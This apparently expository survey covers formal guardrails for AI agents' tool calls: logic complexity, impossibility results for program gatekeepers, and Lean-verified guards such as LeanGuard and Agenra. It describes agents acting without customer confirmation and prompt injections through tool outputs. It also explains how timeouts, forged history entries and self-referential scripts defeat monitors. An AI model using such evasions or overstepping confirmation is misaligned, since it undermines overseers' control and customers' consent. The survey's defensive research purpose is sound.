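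The table shows the worst case for logics the shop might use. *Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion* (2022) and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) collect older results for standard deontic logic and temporal logic. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* gives an algorithm for rules with ranked exceptions. Rybakov and Shkatov (2017) prove in *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables* that modal logic can be undecidable when the rules contain variables.

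| Logic | Something it can express | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional defeasible logic | The court order outranks the privacy rule | Linear time | Maher |
| Knowledge or belief of one agent | The agent knows that Ana has confirmed | NP-complete | *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* |
| Propositional standard deontic logic | The agent ought not to pay order 17 | PSPACE-complete | *Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion* |
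| Knowledge or belief of several agents | The agent knows that Ana believes a colleague approved | PSPACE-complete | *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* |
| Linear temporal logic | From now on, nobody pays order 17 again | NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on the operators | *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* |
| Common knowledge | All agents know the order is frozen, know that they all know, and so on | EXPTIME-complete | *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* |
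| First-order modal logic | For every customer and order, the agent ought not to pay without confirmation | Undecidable | Rybakov and Shkatov |
| Higher-order logic (HOL) | Every purpose an agent could have requires freedom | Undecidable, because it contains first-order logic | Rybakov and Shkatov, on first-order logic |

(The modal and temporal rows give the cost of finding out whether a formula has a model. Where that is NP-complete, finding out whether a conclusion follows is the mirror-image problem, called co-NP-complete.)

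Reasoning about obligation takes more computation than reasoning about one agent's knowledge, even though O and K have the same definition apart from the relation between worlds. *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic* traces the difference to a single principle, that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. In the standard logic of knowledge, this principle lets us rewrite any statement about what an agent knows about its own knowledge as one without nesting, which leaves less to search. The corresponding principle for duty is that if something is not obligatory, it ought to be that it is not obligatory. Adding it would bring standard deontic logic down to NP too, but speed is a poor reason to accept a principle about duty.

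Variables make a bigger difference. Rybakov and Shkatov prove that first-order modal logic is undecidable even with only two variables and a single one-place predicate, and their result covers the first-order version of standard deontic logic. This fragment becomes decidable if each modal operator applies to a formula with at most one free variable. The shop's confirmation rule breaks that condition because its O applies to Pay(c, o), which has two free variables.

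The shop can still avoid the problem because it has a finite list of customers and orders. It can replace a rule about "every customer and order" with a separate propositional copy for each pair. With 1,000 customers and 10,000 orders, one rule becomes ten million. This growth helps to explain why the defeasible logic in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) takes linear time on propositional rules but exponential time on rules in general. However, a request about Ana and order 17 needs only one of the ten million copies.

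Reasoning can still be computationally hard in a logic that does without possible worlds. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* reports that the decision problems of input/output logic are at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP or co-NP. It also reports that a fragment of STIT, a logic of agency that some logics of obligation build on, is undecidable. But all these results concern the worst case. HOL is undecidable, yet the provers Isabelle uses took only milliseconds to find the contradiction in the data-protection example.

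### Proved, refuted, or no answer in time

Undecidability affects the search for a proof but not the check. A proof is a finite list of formulas, and the checker stops at the end of the list, whether or not the logic is decidable. (The check can still be slow. In Lean, a single step may require the kernel to carry out a long computation, so a guardrail should limit checking time too.)

We can therefore look for a proof crudely, by generating all possible lists, shortest first, and checking each one. This search eventually finds a proof if there is one, and otherwise runs forever. Alongside it, we can run a second search through ever larger finite situations for one where the rules hold and the conclusion fails. In some logics, one of the two searches always succeeds. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* uses this pairing to explain why propositional dynamic logic, which describes what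 programs do, is decidable. In first-order logic and HOL, some conclusions that don't follow fail only in infinite situations, and then neither search ends. Sledgehammer and Nitpick are much faster, but they can also leave such cases undecided.

A guardrail that gives a prover two seconds to check whether Ana's refund is permitted can therefore get three results. The prover may prove that the refund is permitted, or it may find a situation that fits the rules and the recorded facts but in which the refund is not permitted. It may also run out of time, and the guardrail then has to allow or block the refund without either result.

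If the guardrail allows actions when the prover runs out of time, an attacker can get a forbidden action through by making the question hard enough. Blocking is safer for payments, but it will stop some lawful refunds, and the customer will get no explanation because no rule forbade the refund. Blocking can also leave a duty unfulfilled. If the agent proposes to erase Ana's address and the prover runs out of time, the shop remains in breach of the GDPR.

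The guardrail should at least record whether it blocked an action after a refutation or after a timeout. A refutation comes with a countermodel that may show what is missing, such as a confirmation nobody recorded. After a timeout, a longer search or a person may still find that the action is permitted. Some designs lose this distinction. The algorithm by Govindarajulu and colleagues calls a first-order prover that returns a proof if one exists and "fail" otherwise. No program can always do both for first-order logic, so in practice "fail" will include timeouts. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) likewise labels an action "refuted" whenever the kernel cannot verify it.

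### Why no gatekeeper can certify every safe program

The limits are stricter when the agent submits a whole program. Suppose it writes a script to process refunds, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether to run it. The gatekeeper might require that the script never perform a forbidden action, that its published output never depend on a secret, or that it eventually answer every request. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves that, for each of these requirements, no gatekeeper can sort all programs correctly if every verdict needs evidence a machine can check.

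The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program does stop, we can confirm this by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program and always learn whether the program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else. The set of programs that stop is therefore confirmable, but the set of programs that run forever is not.

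Let M be any program, and consider a script that runs M and pays every customer twice if M stops. The script breaks the ban on second refunds if and only if M stops. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the script in a sandbox until the second payment. But no procedure can confirm compliance for every compliant script, because it would also have to confirm, for every M that runs forever, that M runs forever, which is impossible. For example, the script could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and pay every customer twice if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This script complies if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

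For confidentiality, the gatekeeper can confirm neither compliance nor violations. Suppose a script publishes a sales report that must read the same whether or not Ana is under investigation for fraud. (Pérez-Acle's observer sees what the script publishes but not when.) Two scripts show the problem:

- One script runs M and, if M stops, publishes whether Ana is under investigation. It keeps the secret exactly if M runs forever, so compliance is not confirmable.
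- The other script publishes "done" at once if Ana is not under investigation. If she is, it runs M and publishes "done" only if M stops. The two reports differ exactly if M runs forever, so violations are not confirmable.

The duty to answer every customer eventually has the same problem. If the customers form an endless numbered queue, a script can run M for n steps for customer n and answer only if M is still running. This script answers every customer if and only if M runs forever, so compliance is not confirmable. Another script answers customers only after M stops. It leaves customers waiting forever if and only if M runs forever, so violations are not confirmable either.

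All of these failures occur because evidence has to be finite. A second payment in a log proves that a script has paid twice, whatever the script does later, but no log can prove that a script will never pay twice. Pérez-Acle proves that for rules about visible behaviour, compliance can be confirmed exactly when every case of compliance is established by some finite record from a collection that a machine can list. The same holds for violations. This result is useful to people who write rules, because "publish a signed record of the confirmation before acting" allows finite evidence of compliance, whereas "never act without confirmation" does not.

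For any gatekeeper that makes no mistakes, we can write a safe program that it will never certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and pays everybody twice if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the gatekeeper would have made a mistake. So no such certificate exists, and the program is safe because it never pays anybody. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple certifiers, and each was only about 940 characters longer than its certifier.

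### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes all three requirements decidable. If the rules cover only the first T steps of a script, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for T steps and see what happens. (For the duty to answer, it also needs a limit on the number of customers.)

In the worst case, the gatekeeper can't do much better than that. Consider a script that runs the gatekeeper on the script's own code. The script pays twice if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". Any verdict that comes early enough for the script to act on is wrong, so a gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly the whole time limit on this script. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against scripts of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran the script for the full time was always right, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

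Programs that nobody designed to deceive are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step trial run missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 128-step trial run missed none at any length, excluding programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could not establish. This is only mildly reassuring for the shop, because random instructions don't resemble scripts written by a language model, and a hijacked agent might write the kind of script that defeats a quick check.

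### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The theorem rules out a perfect sorting of all programs, but the shop doesn't need one. Let P be the set of programs that the rules permit, and let O be those that the gatekeeper must admit, such as the refund scripts the shop relies on every night. The gatekeeper only needs to admit a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A contains everything in O and nothing forbidden. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable A is enough.

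For example, the shop could require every script to be a plain list of refunds, without loops or calls to other programs. A checker can recognise such a list immediately and test each refund on it. Many harmless scripts remain outside A, but the shop never promised to run them. The eBPF verifier takes the same approach to small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

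How many acceptable programs are rejected depends on how crude A is. Pérez-Acle took all toy programs with three, four or five states and admitted only those in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. This admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. With a similarly crude test for confidentiality, which admits only programs that publish nothing, the share admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful methods reject fewer acceptable programs. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in another toy language, they issued safety certificates for 98.2%, without a mistake. Confidentiality was again harder, and they certified 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known.

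### Judging one call against a finite history

When a script tries to pay a refund, a guardrail between the agent and its tools looks up whether somebody has already refunded that order, and blocks the payment if so. This is easier than predicting whether the script will ever pay twice, because the history and the request are both finite.

Logicians call this kind of task model checking, because the program only has to evaluate a formula in one given model. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* gives a simple algorithm for formulas about knowledge. The algorithm goes through the parts of the formula, smallest first, and marks each one true or false at every world. To mark Kφ at a world, it looks up φ at all the worlds the agent can't rule out there. The number of steps is at most the length of the formula times the size of the model. By contrast, finding out whether the same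 formula holds in every model is PSPACE-complete when there are several agents.

But the model may be huge. If the agent is unsure about 30 independent yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion worlds it can't rule out. This is another reason for the shop to define "the agent knows of the confirmation" as "the agent has retrieved the record", which the guardrail can look up.

Rules about the order of events are also easy to evaluate, as long as they only look back. Let "Once φ" mean that φ is true now or was true at some earlier moment, and let "φ Since ψ" mean that ψ was true at some moment and φ has been true ever since. Suppose customers can withdraw a confirmation. For the owner of order o, the shop's rule becomes

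MayPay(o) ⟺ (¬Withdraws(o) Since Confirms(o)) ∧ ¬Once Refunded(o)

The guardrail doesn't have to reread the whole history for each request, because it can update both parts after every event:

Once φ, now = φ now, or Once φ a moment ago

φ Since ψ, now = ψ now, or both φ now and (φ Since ψ) a moment ago

Two stored bits per order are therefore enough, however long the history gets. If Ana confirms on Monday, withdraws on Tuesday and confirms again on Wednesday, the first bit turns on, off and on again. The second bit stays off until the agent pays her, then stays on and blocks any later payment.

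Some requirements don't fit this pattern. No finite history shows whether the agent will eventually answer Ana. If the shop changes "eventually" to "within two days", the guardrail can detect a missed deadline, but it can't make the agent answer. Confidentiality is harder to check because it requires comparing the published sales report with the one the shop would have published if the secret had been different, and the history contains only the first. The shop can adopt a stricter rule that keeps the secret away from any script that publishes, since a script that never reads a secret can't leak it. Checking call by call also has a drawback, because the guardrail may stop a script that has already paid half the customers on its list.

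### Languages that leave things out

Restricting what the rules can contain can also keep decisions feasible. The logic in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (October 2026) allows "obligatory" (O) and "forbidden" (F) only in front of single facts or other norms. The shop can write O Refund ∧ O Notify, but it can't put "and" or "or" inside a duty. This also prevents it from deriving a duty to "refund Ana or insult her".

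With this restriction, no duty implies a different one, so a solver can treat "O Refund" as an ordinary propositional variable. The only axiom for a conditional norm O(x|φ) is that O(x|φ) and φ together imply Ox. To test whether a conclusion follows, a program adds this axiom for every conditional norm in the problem and passes everything to a propositional solver. Deciding whether a formula has a model is NP-complete, as in propositional logic. Conflicting norms can both hold without implying unrelated duties. For example, if the shop has a duty to erase Ana's address and a court forbids the shop to erase it, both O Erase and F Erase are true.

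The paper resolves conflicts between norms by giving each norm a weight and choosing the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. In its example, a self-driving car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right violates the norm with weight 2 and staying put violates the norm with weight 1, so the car stays put.

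If every available decision is logically possible, and every norm and condition depends only on what the agent believes or decides, a fast translation turns this choice into MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with mature solvers. If the agent's beliefs are true, the resulting decision is also the best one given the facts. Nobody has implemented the translation yet, so there are no running times. When the language includes the beliefs of several agents, the paper only conjectures that the logic is PSPACE-complete.

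Amazon's policy language Cedar also limits what users can express in order to make answers predictable. Its policies permit or forbid requests to an application, and every evaluation terminates. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes a translation of these policies into formulas that an SMT solver can decide. An administrator who rewrites a policy can therefore check whether the old and new versions allow exactly the same requests. No program can do this in every case for rules written in unrestricted HOL.

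### What the "5 microseconds" measured

The average of 5 microseconds reported for Cedar is not a measurement of Lean's kernel, although Rashie cites it as evidence that the kernel can verify an agent's actions with almost no delay.

The 5-microsecond figure comes from tests described in AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, Amazon's own account. Cedar has two versions: a short model written in Lean, about which the developers prove theorems, and the Rust program that applications use. To test whether the two agree, the developers generate millions of random inputs, each with policies, data and a request, and run both versions on them. The compiled Lean model takes 5 microseconds per input on average and the Rust program takes 7. Lean's website also describes the 5 microseconds as execution time per test case. Disselkoen and colleagues give medians of 6 and 10 microseconds for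 the component that makes the final decision. During these runs, the model computes "allow" or "deny" as an ordinary program, and Lean neither searches for a proof nor checks one. Many of the test inputs contain only a single policy, so a company with hundreds of policies should expect longer times.

The proofs took much longer. The largest one, which shows that policies accepted by Cedar's validator never cause type errors, took 18 person-days to develop. Lean takes 185 seconds to compile the models and check all 5,714 lines of proof. That is about 30 milliseconds per line, or several thousand times as long as one test input takes. The kernel accounts for only part of this time, because the total also includes compiling the models and running the tactics that build the detailed proofs.

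In the Isabelle prototypes, checking a finished argument took under a second, while finding a proof took from a few milliseconds to well over a minute. Finding a proof is the least predictable step because a small change to a rule can make a search that used to succeed quickly time out.

The shop could probably check a short proof for every refund, since Ana won't notice a half-second delay. That delay might be too long for a trading system, which is what Rashie has in mind. Amazon's figure is good evidence for a different kind of guardrail, one built on a verified decision procedure.

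## Judging actions with a program proved correct in advance

Unlike Cedar, LeanGuard runs the same Lean code that its theorems describe. Sankar and colleagues let its rules refer to earlier events as well as the current state of the database.

### An exchange on its way to the database

Suppose Ana wants to exchange the shoes from order 17 for a more expensive pair. In the paper's version of this case, a tool's output contains a planted instruction to charge the price difference to a gift card that isn't hers. The agent follows the instruction without asking her, and without a guard to block it, the exchange goes through.

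LeanGuard intercepts the call and treats it as untrusted data. A trusted component, the domain adapter, takes a snapshot of the database and derives the facts that the rules depend on, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. The agent writes no rules, proofs or approval records. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the planted text can't establish that Ana agreed.

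Ana's confirmation has to arrive separately. The host software puts together a proposal with the exact action, its arguments, the state of the database and the details shown to her. Her confirmation counts only for that proposal, and only once. If she agrees to pay for blue shoes by credit card, the agent can't use her approval to order red ones or to repeat the exchange.

The guard then applies the policy. For retail this consists of 17 rules in 97 lines of Lean. One is a permit that lists the tools the agent may use. Nearly all the others are requirements: the customer must have identified herself and must own the order, the agent must have read the order's status before changing it, only delivered orders qualify for an exchange, and so on. A policy can also contain forbids, which block an action outright. Let c stand for everything the guard knows about a call, including the facts and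 the history. The guard considers the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, and decides by this rule:

allow(c) ⟺ (∃p ∈ Permits. p(c)) ∧ (∀r ∈ Requirements. r(c)) ∧ (∀f ∈ Forbids. ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The exchange fails because Ana hasn't confirmed it and the gift card isn't on her account. The agent gets back the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. Once Ana confirms a corrected exchange on a trusted screen, the new call passes.

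The last part of the formula, ErrorFree, covers missing data. For example, the ban on second refunds requires ¬Refunded(o). If the record of order 17 has no refund field, a poorly written program might treat Refunded(17) as false, which would make ¬Refunded(17) true and allow the payment. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from a false statement and admits a call only if it can evaluate every relevant part of the policy.

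LeanGuard records a reservation for each admitted call before the call runs. If the connection then drops and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, the reservation stays in place and blocks a second attempt. But Ana's case can't move on until somebody finds out what happened.

### Reading the history backwards

Rules about earlier events use three operators. ONCE and SINCE work as they did in the shop's MayPay rule, and PREVIOUS φ means that φ held at the preceding event. Each operator can have a time limit, for instance to make a confirmation expire after ten minutes. Each can also be restricted to events about one customer, conversation or order. Otherwise, a rule about the agent's last lookup of Ana's order might use a later lookup for Ben instead.

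Sankar and colleagues needed a separate definition of these operators to prove that the program evaluates them correctly. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) provides most of such a definition. Its Lean library defines "next", "eventually", "until" and similar operators on finite and infinite sequences of states, and lets users combine them with any statement Lean can express, including arithmetic. But the library has no operators for referring to earlier states, which Vin and Miller leave to future work.

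LeanGuard gets around this by reversing the history. Suppose the agent identified Ana, Ana confirmed the exchange, and the agent then read the order. LeanGuard lists these events with the newest first and turns the list into a sequence of four states:

[read, confirmed, identified], [confirmed, identified], [identified], [ ]

This sequence runs backward in time, so PREVIOUS becomes "next", ONCE becomes "eventually" and SINCE becomes "until". For example, "once confirmed" holds at the first state because the second state begins with the confirmation.

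The main theorem is that, for every formula and history, the program returns "true" exactly when the reversed history satisfies the LeanLTL version of the formula. Sankar and colleagues extend this result from single formulas to the whole admission decision, including the error condition. Lean checks the proofs when the developers build the policy, not for each call. A script rejects any theorem that relies on an unfinished proof or a nonstandard axiom.

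The theorem rules out some subtle bugs, such as a time limit measured from the wrong event, but not bugs in the basic predicates, because it holds no matter what those predicates mean. If the function that determines who owns an order reads the wrong field, the program and its LeanLTL counterpart both have the same mistake.

*VIGIL* (2026) handles similar rules without a program proved correct in advance. It expands each rule over the recorded calls into a quantifier-free formula and sends an SMT solver one query per decision. The expansion is possible because the record is finite, but the user has to trust the translation and the solver on every call.

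In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran 483 recorded attacks through MonPoly, an unverified monitor for temporal rules, and VeriMon, a related monitor verified in Isabelle. Both flagged the same 347 attacks, which is some evidence that a mature monitor can be right without a proof, at least on simple rules.

The history itself caused more trouble, because a rule that flagged payments to unknown payees treated a payee as known if the name appeared in the right format anywhere in the record. Forged entries defeated this check in nearly every run. Once the rule accepted only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made, forgeries of the tested kind stopped working, and the monitor still caught as many attacks as before. This supports LeanGuard's design, which takes its facts from the database and its own log.

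### Results with ordinary customers

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on *τ²-Bench* (2025), which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They formalized only the parts of each written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the Lean definitions and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. The proofs don't show how well such translations preserve the meaning of a written policy.

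Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without a guard, with a guard that only reported that it had blocked a call, and with a guard that also gave feedback. The 27B model played the customer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models:

| Domain | No guard | Guard, bare denial | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
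| Retail | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Airline | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Telecom | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| All | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

Without a guard, at least 33 forbidden calls changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. In 17 of these calls, the agent had skipped a required earlier step. The true number may be higher because Sankar and colleagues found the violations by replaying the conversations, and they couldn't tell from a replay whether the customer had confirmed.

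LeanGuard let no forbidden call through. This follows from its design, because the same rules define what is forbidden and decide what may run. The experiment still confirms that the enforcement worked, since none of the 1,702 calls it blocked was executed. Many of them would have done no harm anyway. In 534 cases, for example, a telecom agent tried to use a tool that only the customer can operate, such as a setting on the customer's own phone.

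The drop in solved tasks depends on the feedback. With bare denials, the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% is statistically significant. With feedback, the average drop to 70.9% is not, but there is a real drop in retail. In a repeat with four runs per task, the 4B model's success in retail fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. A rule that lets the agent modify each order only once may be partly responsible. It is stricter than the written policy and applied to 158 of the stopped calls.

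The scoring also puts the guard at a disadvantage. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes a run as successful if the final database exactly matches the target. An agent that changes the right order without asking the customer therefore still gets full marks.

Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge each conversation against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without a guard and 6.5% with the guard and feedback. The judge made mistakes because it didn't have some of the facts that LeanGuard had checked. For instance, it flagged some conversations in which the agent had turned on roaming for customers who were abroad, according to the simulator. Other flags concerned rules that nobody had formalized, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

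A few flags revealed that the language model simulating the trusted confirmation screen sometimes recorded the wrong approval. For example, it sometimes left out a limit the customer had placed on the payment. The theorem guarantees that a matching, unused confirmation was on record, but not that the customer had agreed to those terms.

Detecting consent in a conversation is hard. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs of the older τ-bench, whose policy requires confirmation before any change. The agent attempted a change in 88.7% of the runs, but only 52.5% contained recognizable permission from the customer beforehand. Either the agents often didn't ask for confirmation or the search missed many of the customers' replies. A real shop can avoid the problem by having Ana press a button next to the exact terms.

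### Under attack

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents under attack in simulated applications from 14 domains. Sankar and colleagues ran seven of them. In a direct attack the malicious instruction comes from the user, and in an indirect one it reaches the agent through its environment. Each cell of the table gives the success rate without the guard, followed by the rate with LeanGuard and feedback:

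| Domain | Ordinary tasks | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
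| File system | 22.2% → 3.0% | not tested | 5.3% → 0.0% |
| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

So many ordinary tasks failed because the agents could only read data. Under the DTap policy, an agent needs an exact grant for every effect of a call, and sensitive changes also need a fresh confirmation and an independent review. In the experiment, agents received grants to read the customer's own records and public data, but none to change anything, so they couldn't book a trip or place a trade. In the medical domain they couldn't even register the patient, which accounts for about half of all the ordinary tasks lost. Telecom avoided these losses because its ordinary tasks rarely require a change.

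The zeros in travel and finance therefore overstate how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that is allowed to act. A refund agent has to pay people, and neither benchmark tests such an agent under attack. The attacks in DTap targeted agents that had no permission to change anything, and τ²-bench, where agents could change the database, included no attacks.

In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guard, LeanGuard had allowed no tool call that changed anything, and in 158 of them it had allowed no call at all. The harm was in the text of the agent's reply, which a guard on tool calls does not control. For example, a reply could give the wrong amount for a bill. Among the customer-service and travel attacks judged on the reply alone, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2% with the guard.

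### What happens after a denial

When agents were told only that a call was blocked, they tried the same call again after 30% of denials, compared with 22% when the denial came with feedback. Feedback also raised, from 5.5% to 9.1%, the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly by first meeting the missing requirement. The share stayed small partly because many of the denied actions should never happen. Only small models were tested, and stronger ones might make better use of the feedback.

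Lean can also look for a permitted version of the call without involving the model. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent asks to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, Lean can change the request to 40 and prove that the policy admits it. The search tries up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference. For each one it has to establish that

EditOK(x, x′) ∧ allow(c with x′ in place of x)

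where x stands for the original arguments and x′ for the edited ones. EditOK defines which edits preserve what the user wanted. The search returns the first edit for which it finds a proof, and Lean's kernel checks that proof.

Sankar and colleagues replayed the 1,613 calls that the policy had denied on τ²-bench. Changing the arguments could help with only 252 of them. The rest needed something else, such as the customer's approval or an earlier step, or were calls that the agent shouldn't have made. Lean found a proved repair for 88 of the 252, with a median search time of 2 milliseconds and a maximum of 70. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method.

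The search ran after the conversations ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were sensible, although agents that find the right call may just do better in general.

A proof of repair shows that the shop's rules allow the new call, but whether Ana would accept it depends on how well EditOK captures what she wants. For example, she may have asked for a gift card because she no longer has the credit card she paid with. A live system should therefore ask her again. It would have to do so anyway if her confirmation covered only the original arguments.

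### Norms that fit this language, and norms that don't

LeanGuard's rules are conditions for authorizing an action. They have operators for past events but none for obligation or belief. If the shop writes two contradictory requirements, the formula is false and the guard blocks the call, so the conflict can't authorize other actions.

Some norms about knowledge translate well. A rule that an agent must know an order's status before changing it can be replaced by a rule that the agent must read the status first. But the rule against letting a customer believe that a colleague has approved a refund has no such substitute.

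Like any guard that only judges proposed actions, LeanGuard can't make an agent act, but the shop can partly compensate by blocking everything else. Suppose a colleague has refunded an order without confirmation, and the agent now ought to notify the customer. If the history includes the colleague's action, the shop can attach this requirement to every tool except the one that sends the notice:

¬(¬Notified SINCE UnconfirmedRefund)

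The condition holds unless there has been an unconfirmed refund and the agent has not sent a notice since. Until the agent sends the notice, it can do nothing else for that customer. This captures part of a contrary-to-duty obligation, but an agent that stops working would still comply.

### Tools with unpredictable effects

LeanGuard also depends on information about what each tool does. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects, and almost half of these were general shell commands. A shell command can run any program, so it may be hard to tell from its text what it will change.

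*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs each command in a disposable sandbox. It records which files the command reads and writes and which network requests the command attempts, then translates these into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". A policy engine written in Lean then decides whether to apply the file changes and release the requests, or discard both.

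The engine also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, then copies the shop's customer list into that report and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report now contains sensitive data.

Sistla and colleagues prove general facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule can never override a denial. Users can also check their own policy against an invariant, such as that the agent never gains access to secrets. The researchers haven't proved that the translation from system calls to abstract actions is correct, but they test it with randomly generated commands. On two benchmarks with coding agents, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through activity the sandbox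 can't trace, such as database queries, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data.

### Permissions that run out

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, also check each call with a compiled Lean program, but they concentrate on permissions that an agent can use up. Suppose a shop's first permission allows one refund on order 18 and its second allows one refund on order 17. The agent can refund order 17 and then order 18. The shop then widens the first permission to cover either order. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so a refund on order 17 now uses up the widened one, and Agenra blocks the proper refund on order 18. The agent can also improperly refund order 17 twice, once under each permission.

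No method of choosing permissions avoids such losses in every case. Suppose one permission covers a single refund on order 17 or 18, another covers a single refund on order 17 or 19, and the first request is for order 17. Whichever permission the guard uses up, the next request may be for the order that only that permission covered.

Agenra can check a revision before the shop installs it. A Python program proposes a way to match uses of the old permissions to uses of the new ones. Lean then checks that whenever the old permissions could cover a call, the new ones can too, no matter how many calls came before. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. The check certified all 21 that kept every workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

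They treat safety as a separate question. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two passes the check because every old workflow still works, but it also allows a second message that the task was meant to rule out.

The same example shows how a verified program can faithfully enforce an incomplete policy. The original rules required the message to contain public data but did not require the data to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls captured in trials with real agents, these rules admitted five messages with text from the wrong source. The researchers' handwritten guard admitted none of them. After the researchers added a rule about the origin of the text, Agenra rejected all five and still allowed every legitimate order of steps.

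In those trials, planted instructions led an unguarded Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Both Agenra and the handwritten guard reduced this to zero. The model finished its task in only 5 of 20 runs, whether it had either guard or none. Three configurations of newer Claude models resisted all the scored attacks without a guard, so those trials couldn't show a benefit from either guard. These results are evidence that a guard helps vulnerable agents, but not that a proved guard blocks more attacks than a careful handwritten one. The benefit of the proofs is clearer when the rules change, because running a few workflows can easily miss the one that a revision has broken.

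Agenra also reports timings for the guard in use, which Sankar and colleagues don't do for ordinary admission decisions. Workflows of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds, depending on the application, including the time to run the simple local tools. That was up to twice as long as with an equivalent guard in Python. The Lean guard still relies on unproved Python code to translate the policy and to pass each call to Lean and then to the tool.

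### Checking the plan before it runs

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) uses Lean earlier, to check an agent's workflow before it starts. A workflow is a graph of steps, each with instructions for the model. Lean first checks the structure, for example that every variable a step reads has been written by an earlier step. It then checks the conditions attached to each step. If paying Ana requires her confirmation, some earlier step must be meant to obtain it, and the result must reach the payment step. A workflow fails this check if the payment step starts a fresh conversation and never receives the confirmation.

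Writing all these conditions would be tedious for people, so a language model derives them from the instructions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes (2.5%). Correcting the mistakes changed none of the verdicts.

Workflows that passed the check led to better results. On 50 hard programming tasks, five models solved an average of 58.3% with workflows that had passed and 43.5% with workflows that had failed. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. These averages rest on only three passing and three failing workflows per benchmark, so the passing ones might have been better for other reasons. A repair experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers fixed the defect Lean had identified in one failing workflow, GPT-5.2's success on the programming tasks rose from 52% to 62%. All of these tests measure whether the agent completes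 its task, not whether it follows rules about what it may do.

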